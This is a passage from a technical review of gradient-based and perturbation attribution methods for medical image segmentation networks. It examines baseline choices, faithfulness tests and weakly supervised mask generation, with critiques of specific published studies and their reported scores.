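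The simplest substitute is air. *Efficient KernelSHAP* removes parts of a CT scan by setting them to −1024 on the Hounsfield scale, on which air is about −1000 and water is 0. The paper calls this physically meaningful but acknowledges that it may produce images unlike the training data. The zero baseline of Chrabaszcz and colleagues also corresponds to −1024, because they rescaled values from [−1024, 1024] to [0, 1].

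On their scale, lung tissue at −800 Hounsfield units becomes 0.11 and muscle at 50 becomes 0.52. With equal average gradients, a muscle voxel would get almost five times as much attribution as a lung voxel. An air baseline also means that the attributions explain why a voxel is aorta rather than part of an empty scanner, so anything that shows a patient is present may get credit.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) also finds no obvious baseline for medical images, and uses expected gradients, which averages over the training images. This can be a problem for a normal organ because, if all scans are aligned, the heart is in roughly the same place in every baseline. A region that scores 0.95 in the patient's scan may score 0.9 on average in the others, so the attributions would sum to only the 0.05 difference. The map would explain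 how this heart differs from other hearts, not why the network labels it as a heart.

A segmentation label applies to a location in the scan, so the baseline only needs to show something else there. For a patch-based network, the baseline could be a patch from a part of the body without the organ. To study the organ's edge, it could be the same scan with the edge moved a few millimetres. Another option is to fill the organ with plausible surrounding tissue, which *Efficient KernelSHAP* names as future work for its removals. A straight path from any of these baselines would still pass through blends of two anatomies, and it is unclear whether the attribution maps would be better than those from an air baseline.

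The baseline also determines what the sign of an attribution means. In vessel segmentation, a negative gradient means only that brightening the voxel would lower the vessel score. If the voxel is dark, its darkness may be evidence for the vessel. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) explains 3D vessel segmentation with plain gradients and reads a negative gradient as evidence for "background". Integrated gradients accounts for the voxel's darkness, provided that the baseline is brighter than the voxel.

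### Brain tissue and the whole-output target

In *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications*, You and Reyes (2022) adapted integrated gradients to a U-Net that divides brain MRI slices into grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid. They wanted to know why changing the contrast or texture of the images improves segmentation. They combined the anatomy of 500 real brains with 42 simulated scanner settings to produce 21,000 images. They used 320 brains for training, 80 for validation and 100 for testing, then varied the contrast or texture of the training and test images independently, with 41 levels each.

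Their scalar target is the sum of a tissue's probabilities over all 82,944 output pixels. The formula in the paper places the images on the path at

$$x' - \beta\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

At $\beta = 1$, this formula gives $2x' - x$ instead of the input $x$. With a baseline of zeros, the path would end at the negative of the image. The text describes $\beta = 1$ as the input, so the minus sign is probably a misprint for the plus sign in the standard formula, which Walker and colleagues also give.

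If the code contained the same error, the attributions could be seriously wrong. The strip would not reveal it, because a linear network has the same gradient everywhere. But if the network's outputs passed through a ReLU, every sum along the wrong path would be negative, so all attributions would be zero. A completeness check would catch this.

The paper doesn't specify the baseline either. The images had been normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a baseline of zeros would be average brightness rather than black. You and Reyes integrated with the trapezoidal rule, apparently in 16 steps, which they describe as a compromise between accuracy, computing time and memory.

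With the best combination of contrast changes, the Dice score rose from 0.813 to 0.897 for grey matter and from 0.841 to 0.908 for white matter. In the grey matter maps, the attribution for the best models was concentrated along the edge between grey and white matter. For the worst models, it also appeared in "unrelated" areas such as the interior of the white matter. You and Reyes call this an attention shift. They averaged the maps over 20 trained models per setting, but judged them only by eye.

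The choice of target offers a simpler explanation for the shift. Because the target includes every output pixel, the map also explains pixels that the network labels wrongly. In some of the settings that performed badly, the network labelled white matter as grey matter, so a faithful map for grey matter should show attribution inside the white matter. A map for only the correctly labelled pixels would test whether the network also used different evidence for them.

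They also noticed that the maps for grey and white matter looked like inverted versions of each other, and linked this to confusion between the two tissues. If the network ends in a softmax, much of this inversion is expected, because the class probabilities at each output pixel add up to 1 for any image. Since that total never changes, each input pixel's attributions add up to zero across the classes. Where the attributions for fluid and background are small, those for grey and white matter must therefore be nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

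The scaling of the maps makes the signs harder to read. It sets the 5th percentile of the attributions to −1 and the 95th to 1, to prevent bright tissue from dominating. But rescaling the whole map leaves each pixel's factor $x_i - x_i'$ in place, and it can also move the zero point. If the percentiles are −1 and 3, a pixel with no attribution gets a value of −0.5 and looks like evidence against the tissue.

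### How much organs depend on each other in chest CT

Agg²Exp, a method by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, computes a map for each organ and then adds up the absolute attributions within each of the other organs. This reduces a map of millions of voxels to 17 shares. They applied it to Swin UNETR, an attention-based network they had trained to segment 16 structures in chest CT scans.

To choose an attribution method, they compared several on 32 public and 127 private scans. They measured faithfulness by repeatedly setting 50,176 random voxels to zero and correlating the drop in the target with the attribution of those voxels. Sensitivity is how much the attribution map changes when the scan gets slightly noisier, so lower is better. The table gives averages over seven labels, with the public scans first.

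| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.383 / 0.411 | 1.130 / 1.244 | 12 / 27 |
| SmoothGrad (plain gradients) | 0.331 / 0.309 | 0.773 / 0.874 | 209 / 509 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.213 / 0.248 | 0.848 / 0.943 | 210 / 510 |
| KernelSHAP, organs | 0.158 / 0.040 | 0.346 / 0.181 | 857 / 2,087 |
| KernelSHAP, cubes | 0.038 / 0.009 | 0.157 / 0.341 | 4,278 / 10,427 |

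Integrated gradients was less faithful than the plain gradient on both sets of scans, which is surprising because the test sets voxels to zero, the same value as the baseline. The number of steps may be the cause. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 20 and did not include completeness among their four criteria. In Swain and Singhi's tests on photographs, completeness gaps were large even with more steps. The comparison shows that 20 steps from an air baseline worked poorly on this network, but not how well the exact integral would do.

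The test is also unfair to KernelSHAP, which gives all voxels in an organ or cube the same value. Thousands of randomly scattered voxels fall into these units in almost the same proportions every time, so their total attribution hardly varies and can't correlate strongly with anything. *Efficient KernelSHAP* avoids this by removing whole units. But units that ignore organ boundaries scored best for correct predictions, mainly because some of them contained the target itself, and removing the spleen, for example, changes the segmentation of the spleen. A high deletion score for a gradient map may likewise only show that the map marks the organ, which the mask already does.

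Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for the rest of their analysis, so their findings about organs do not come from integrated gradients. Most of the attribution for ribs was on the ribs themselves, while the heart and lungs contributed a lot for the pulmonary vein. The trachea and thyroid depended least on context, and the attribution for the lungs was almost entirely outside the segmented region.

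The result for the lungs would score very badly if judged by the share of attribution outside the mask, but it may be legitimate. Each label is a single lobe, and the lobes look much alike inside, so the network probably needs the surrounding anatomy to tell them apart. A dark baseline can't be the cause, because SmoothGrad with plain gradients does not multiply by the difference from a baseline. The study did not alter the surrounding organs to see whether the lobes' labels changed, so noise remains a possible cause.

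They also looked for unusual cases by using an algorithm to give each scan an anomaly score based on the 17 shares. Scans with unusual shares for the right lower lobe often showed severe changes in or near the right lung. For 8 of the 17 labels, the anomaly score correlated significantly with the Dice score on the 32 public scans, most strongly for the right lower lobe (0.61). Only three of the correlations would remain significant after a strict correction for 17 tests. The correlations are positive, probably because common software for this algorithm gives unusual cases lower scores. If so, scans with more unusual shares tended to have worse segmentations.

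### Replacing the surroundings

One can measure the influence of context without gradients by altering it. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a square of 32 by 32 pixels and record the Dice score inside it.
2. Replace a patch of 8 by 8 pixels outside the square with a random block from another image in the same dataset.
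3. Do this three times. If the Dice score hardly changes, count the patch as irrelevant.
4. Otherwise, average the change over 50 replacements. The patch is helpful if the score falls without it and harmful if the score rises.

Blocks from real images avoid some problems of black or blurred patches, which may not change a dark or smooth part of a scan. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 networks on 50 photographs of skin lesions and 28 photographs of blood vessels in the retina. The table shows the percentage of helpful, harmful and irrelevant patches for four of the networks.

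| Network | Skin lesions | Retinal vessels |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 15 / 15 / 71 | 8 / 8 / 84 |
| Swin-Unet (attention within windows) | 14 / 12 / 74 | 3 / 2 / 95 |
| TransUNet (convolutions and global attention) | 28 / 37 / 35 | 31 / 34 / 35 |
| MCU-RE (convolutions and sequential scanning) | 35 / 29 / 35 | 7 / 5 / 87 |

How much the surrounding context matters depends on both the network and the task. MCU-RE responded to about two thirds of the patches around skin lesions, but to only an eighth of those around vessels. A share of attribution outside the mask that is normal for TransUNet could indicate noise in a U-Net.

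Jiang and colleagues conclude from the number of harmful patches that deceptive patterns are common, but most of the effects are tiny. For skin lesions, most patches raised or lowered the Dice score by between 0.02 and 0.2. These are apparently percentage points, since U-Net's largest drop averaged 4.17 and a Dice score can't exceed 1. A patch that passes the screening counts as helpful or harmful however small its average effect, and random fluctuations would also produce similar numbers of helpful and harmful patches.

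Their maps identified influential patches better than two earlier methods for segmentation, with an average score of 0.37 on skin lesions, compared with 0.15 and 0.09. The test is partly circular, because the method selects patches by the effect of perturbing them, and the test then perturbs those same patches. The comparison did not include integrated gradients.

Their procedure would nevertheless be a good test for integrated gradients. One could compute an integrated-gradients map for the same square and compare it with the effect of replacing each patch. Attribution would probably be noise on patches whose replacement makes no difference, and context on the others. The comparison should use the change in the scalar target instead of the Dice score, because a patch can raise the class score at every pixel and still make the segmentation worse.

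### Attribution outside the mask and segmentation errors

If attribution maps spread outside the mask when a network fails, they could serve as a warning. Sakib, Roby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dissecting Model Failures in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Segmentation through Explainability-Driven Analysis*, using CT scans of aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. They used a gradient-weighted map from the encoder's last block, not integrated gradients. They report a strong positive correlation between the share of the map outside the mask and the segmentation error. On difficult slices, the map often highlighted neighbouring vessels.

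This doesn't show that misplaced attribution causes the errors. When a network mistakes a neighbouring vessel for the aneurysm, a faithful map of its output should highlight that vessel. The share also can't be computed for a new patient, because it requires the ground-truth mask. The anomaly scores of Chrabaszcz and colleagues need only the predicted masks, so they would be more practical as a warning.

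Sakib and colleagues then used the map in training, rewarding agreement between the map and the predicted mask. On difficult slices, the Dice score for the outer wall of the aneurysm rose from 86.8% to 97.3%, but most of this gain came from other changes made at the same time, since a version without the map's guidance already reached 96.4%. The guidance helped more with the lumen, the channel through which blood flows, raising the score from 94.6% to 97.1%. After such training, a map that stays inside the mask is weaker evidence that the network uses the right tissue, because the training rewarded such maps.

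## Drawing segmentation masks from a classifier's attributions

Ground-truth masks for training a segmentation network are scarce in medicine because drawing them takes up doctors' time and privacy concerns make data hard to obtain (Ma, Stathaki and Lazarou, *No Masks Needed*, 2025). An image-level label such as "tumour" or "no tumour" takes far less work. Weakly supervised segmentation aims to produce masks from such labels or from other rough annotations such as boxes and scribbles. According to the survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), full masks have led to more accurate results than these rougher annotations in many studies.

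One approach is to train a classifier on the image-level labels, compute an attribution map for its prediction, and turn the map into a mask. The map then has to show the whole lesion, not just the pixels the classifier used.

### The pipeline of *No Masks Needed*

Ma and colleagues call their method ExplainSeg. It works as follows:

1. Take a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches, which has already learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Add a classification layer and train it on the image-level labels, usually with most of the other layers frozen.
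2. Compute integrated gradients for the predicted class, averaged over five noisy copies of the image.
3. Optionally, multiply the attribution map by a feature map from inside the transformer, to suppress outlying pixels.
4. Turn the result into a mask, either by morphological processing or by a normalised cut.
5. Refine the edges of the mask with a dense conditional random field (DenseCRF).

Morphological processing first increases the map's contrast and applies a threshold. It then removes artefacts at the border, dilates the marked regions, erodes them and fills small holes. Dilation adds a rim of pixels to each region, and erosion removes one. Dilating first joins fragments of a lesion, but an isolated pixel remains because it grows and then shrinks back to its original size. Eroding first would delete that pixel, along with any lesion of the same size.

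A normalised cut treats the pixels as a network of points $V$, with stronger links between more similar pixels. It divides them into two groups $A$ and $B$ so as to minimise

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Assoc}(A,V)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Assoc}(B,V)},$$

where $\mathrm{Cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the links between the groups and $\mathrm{Assoc}(A,V)$ is the total strength of the links from $A$ to all pixels. If $A$ is a single pixel, the division cuts all its links to other pixels, so the first term is 1, its maximum. The method therefore tends not to split off lone pixels, which is useful for a noisy map.

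DenseCRF adjusts the initial mask using the original image, and tends to give nearby pixels of similar colour the same label. It can therefore extend the mask to tissue that the classifier didn't use. This may improve the segmentation, but the mask is then no longer an explanation of the prediction.

Ma and colleagues don't report which baseline they used, how many steps they took along the path, or how they handled negative attributions. They chose integrated gradients because it works with most networks. They rejected Grad-CAM because its heatmaps were too coarse for fine structures in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures from those experiments.

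Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, since with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image yields a grid of only 14 by 14 values. But Grad-CAM has done better than integrated gradients in other studies. *Weakly supervised segmentation models as explainable radiological classifiers for lung tumour detection* (O'Shea, Manickavasagar and colleagues, 2023) reports a PR-AUC of 0.36 for the best Grad-CAM maps and 0.11 for integrated gradients on CT scans of lung tumours. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* cites a chest X-ray study in which Grad-CAM did best of seven methods, though all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

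### How noise becomes a segmentation error

The usual measure of a mask is the Dice score,

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{(TP + FP) + (TP + FN)},$$

where $TP$ is the number of lesion pixels that the mask marks, $FP$ the number of healthy pixels it marks, and $FN$ the number of lesion pixels it misses. Suppose a lesion has 100 pixels, and the mask marks 80 of them and 60 stray pixels elsewhere. The score is 160/240 = 0.67. Removing the strays raises it to 160/180 = 0.89, whereas adding the 20 missing pixels and keeping the strays would give only 200/260 = 0.77.

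The same 60 stray pixels lower the score more when the lesion is small. If the lesion has only 20 pixels and the mask covers 16 of them, the score falls to 32/96 = 0.33.

Stray pixels become false islands in the mask when their attribution exceeds the threshold. Otsu's method, which Ma and colleagues describe as the simplest option, splits the pixels into two groups at the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. It finds two groups in almost any map, so it would mark a false lesion even on a healthy scan.

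When attribution is concentrated on the border of a lesion, the mask has a hole in the middle. For example, *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* reports that integrated gradients highlighted the boundaries of cell nuclei. In a hypothetical image of 1,000 pixels with a square lesion of 10 by 10, the 36 pixels on the lesion's rim have an attribution of 10, the 64 inside have 2, and the healthy pixels have 0. Otsu's method puts the threshold between 2 and 10, so the mask is a ring with a Dice score of 72/136 = 0.53. Filling the hole gives a perfect mask. But if the ring has a gap, the inside is connected to the outside, and hole filling fails unless dilation closes the gap first.

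Tissue can also disappear from the segmentation when positive and negative attributions cancel. If a lesion pixel gets 0.3 in two of the five noisy copies and −0.2 in the other three, its average is zero and it is assigned to the background, even though it affected the score in every copy. Keeping only positive values can similarly remove the interiors of lesions like those in the 2017 retina map, which were negative. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) notes that with signed scores there may be no positive values inside the object's mask. Taking absolute values would keep such tissue but also turn negative noise into false islands.

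The threshold matters too. *BMAD* (2023), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in medical images, leaves Dice out of its main comparison because the best threshold differs between models and datasets. Tuning the threshold against ground-truth masks requires some of the masks that the method was meant to replace.

### What the masks scored

Ma and colleagues tested ExplainSeg on microscope images of cell nuclei (NuInsSeg), mammograms (CBIS-DDSM) and colonoscopy images of polyps (Kvasir-SEG). They compared it with TokenCut and MaskCut, which find objects without labels, and with MICRA-Net, a network for microscopy. The table gives mean Dice scores.

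| Method | Nuclei | Mammograms | Polyps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, morphology | 0.160 | 0.343 | 0.446 |
| Attributions, normalised cut | 0.206 | 0.437 | 0.414 |
| Attributions times features, morphology | 0.224 | 0.323 | 0.456 |
| Attributions times features, normalised cut | 0.201 | 0.256 | 0.459 |
| TokenCut | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.284 |
| MICRA-Net | 0.141 | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| MaskCut | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.484 |

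All four variants beat the other methods on nuclei and mammograms, but none matched MaskCut on polyps. Ma and colleagues say MaskCut did better there because colonoscopy images resemble the ordinary photographs its network was trained on. No optional step helped for every type of image. For example, multiplying by the feature map before a normalised cut improved the score for polyps but lowered it from 0.437 to 0.256 for mammograms.

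The competing methods were weak because TokenCut and MaskCut had not been adapted to medical images, and MICRA-Net had been trained on fluorescence images of neurons. The table includes no supervised network trained on the same data, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training without masks.

Two of the mammogram results are also inconsistent. The paper reports intersection over union (IoU) as well, which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. For a single image,

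$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}.$$

This curve flattens as IoU rises, so the mean Dice score can't exceed the value the formula gives for the mean IoU. For features combined with normalised cut, the mean IoU of 0.115 allows a mean Dice of at most 0.206, but the paper gives 0.256. The mean Dice for features combined with morphology also slightly exceeds its limit. Either some of these figures are wrong or the two measures were averaged in different ways.

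For the polyps, the claim that no masks are needed isn't quite true. Every image in Kvasir-SEG contains a polyp, so to get negative examples, Ma and colleagues cut the images into patches and labelled each patch by whether the ground-truth mask had any polyp pixels there. They nevertheless state that fine-tuning used no information from the masks. A doctor could label patches without drawing outlines, but such labels would still give the network the polyp's rough location. The scores for all three datasets also include the images used to train the classifier.

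### Enough evidence is not the whole lesion

A noise-free attribution map can still make a poor mask. A classifier is trained to predict the correct label, so if part of a lesion is enough to do that, it need not use the rest. Suppose it uses only 30 of a lesion's 100 pixels and the map marks exactly those 30. The map is faithful to the classifier, but its Dice score as a mask is 60/130 = 0.46, lower than that of the mask with 60 stray pixels.

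Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* with 10,000 artificial images. The "healthy" half contained only blurred noise. Each "patient" image also had a square in the centre and another at the upper left or lower right. The central square was enough to recognise a patient, and integrated gradients highlighted only that square, mostly its edges. If the two squares are the same size, even a perfect mask of the central one would have a Dice score of only 2/3.

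They measured how well the maps correlated with the true pattern. Integrated gradients reached 0.36, while their own method reached 0.94. Instead of using a classifier, their method trains a generator to change a patient image until a second network can't tell it from a healthy one, so the generator has to remove both squares.

On brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, the gradient-based maps were very noisy and tended to mark only the hippocampus, although the disease affects many other regions. Baumgartner and colleagues think the classifier had probably learned to ignore the other regions. They didn't test this by altering those regions, but the artificial images make it plausible.

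The problem should be worst when one label covers many lesions. In one dataset used by *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, retinal images with microaneurysms contain a median of 8.5 separate marked regions, and a classifier may need only one or two of them to give the right answer. The mammograms in *No Masks Needed* raise a related difficulty, because their labels mainly separate benign from malignant lesions. The parts of a lesion that look the same in both kinds don't help the classifier tell them apart, even though they belong in the mask.

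*Beyond Discriminative Regions* (2023) proposes combining gradient maps from many random crops of an image to recover the parts of an object that activation maps leave out. This may work because a crop can remove the strongest evidence and make the network rely on what remains. But if the network doesn't respond to a region in any crop, a faithful map won't highlight that region.

### Comparisons with supervised segmentation

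*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attribution methods with a U-Net trained on masks at locating pneumothorax in chest X-rays. The U-Net reached a PR-AUC of 0.404. The best attribution method, XRAI, reached 0.224, and the worst, integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.024. *No Masks Needed* starts from the same kind of map.

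They also averaged all the training and validation masks into one image and used it for every patient. It scored 0.142, significantly better than integrated gradients with or without averaging. With the averaged version of integrated gradients, a trained network's maps were not significantly better than a random network's.

These results can't be attributed solely to the classifier using only part of the lesion. Arun and colleagues used only 25 steps, and if their baseline was black, it would have suppressed attribution on the dark pneumothorax. The classifier may also have used evidence outside the masks, such as a chest tube. XRAI's lead should also be interpreted cautiously, because its maps still resembled the originals after all the weights were randomised. Part of its score probably comes from dividing the image into segments. Arun and colleagues recommend a segmentation or detection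 network for locating disease.

Früh, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly supervised segmentation of tumor lesions in PET-CT hybrid imaging*, made masks from activation maps instead of integrated gradients. The best activation-map method had a median Dice score of 0.47, compared with 0.72 for a supervised U-Net and 0.29 for a simple brightness threshold. Grad-CAM reached only 0.12, so the advantage it showed in other studies does not always hold. All the weakly supervised methods underestimated the size of large tumours, as one would expect if the classifier needs only part of a tumour to detect it. They also overestimated the size of small tumours, possibly because the maps are coarse.

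In the lung tumour study, integrated gradients reliably surrounded the tumour, but the marked regions were neither continuous nor specific to it. The baseline may be responsible. O'Shea and colleagues don't report which one they used, but they only divided the scans' Hounsfield values by 1,000, so an array of zeros would correspond to water. A tumour at 50 Hounsfield units would differ from this baseline by 0.05, and the lung around it, at −800, by 0.8. With equal gradients, a lung voxel would get 16 times as much attribution as a tumour voxel.

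They also built a U-Net that computes a tumour probability for every voxel and uses the highest one as its prediction for the whole image, so one confident voxel is enough for a positive prediction. It needs only image-level labels. On scans from other hospitals, 78% of the voxels it marked were tumour, but it found only 24% of the annotated tumour, for a Dice score of 0.33. The annotations included some surrounding lung, which accounts for part of the shortfall. During training, the quality of the voxel predictions kept changing after the error on the image labels had levelled off, so good classification doesn't guarantee a good mask.

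*Deep superpixel generation and clustering for weakly supervised segmentation of brain tumors* gives a cleaner estimate of how much accuracy is lost by training with only image-level labels, because it compares the same pipeline trained with and without masks. The Dice score on the test images was 0.835 with masks and 0.691 without. Without masks, it was 0.737 on the images the classifier got right and 0.059 on the others, so the mask was usually useless when the classifier was wrong.

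### Testing each candidate lesion separately

Atad, Marka and colleagues (2025), in *Hide-and-Seek Attribution*, try to find every lesion by testing candidates one at a time. They segment metastases in CT images of vertebrae, using a classifier trained only on the labels "healthy" and "malignant":

1. Generate a healthy version of the vertebra and mark the regions where it differs from the original. These are the candidates.
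2. Keep one candidate as it is and replace all the others with their healthy versions.
3. Pass the edited image through the generative model to make it more realistic, and compute the probability of malignancy.
4. Divide the rise in probability above that of the healthy version by the rise for the original image. Keep the candidate if the result is at least 0.5.

For example, if the probability is 0.95 for the original, 0.05 for the healthy version and 0.77 with one candidate left in place, that candidate scores (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.8 and stays in the mask. If two lesions are each enough for the diagnosis, both score near 1, whereas deleting them one at a time would make both look irrelevant. But if three lesions each contribute a third of the rise, all three score below 0.5 and are left out of the mask.

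The Dice score was 0.87 for lesions that form extra bone and 0.78 for lesions that destroy it. The best of the other weakly supervised methods, which did not include integrated gradients, scored 0.74 and 0.55. Published supervised methods scored 0.71 and 0.83 for bone-destroying lesions, but on different scans.

These scores cover only lesions that the method found at least in part. All 94 test vertebrae, from 17 patients, contained a lesion. The ground-truth masks for bone-destroying lesions are uncertain, since a second radiologist's masks reached a Dice score of only 0.51 against them.
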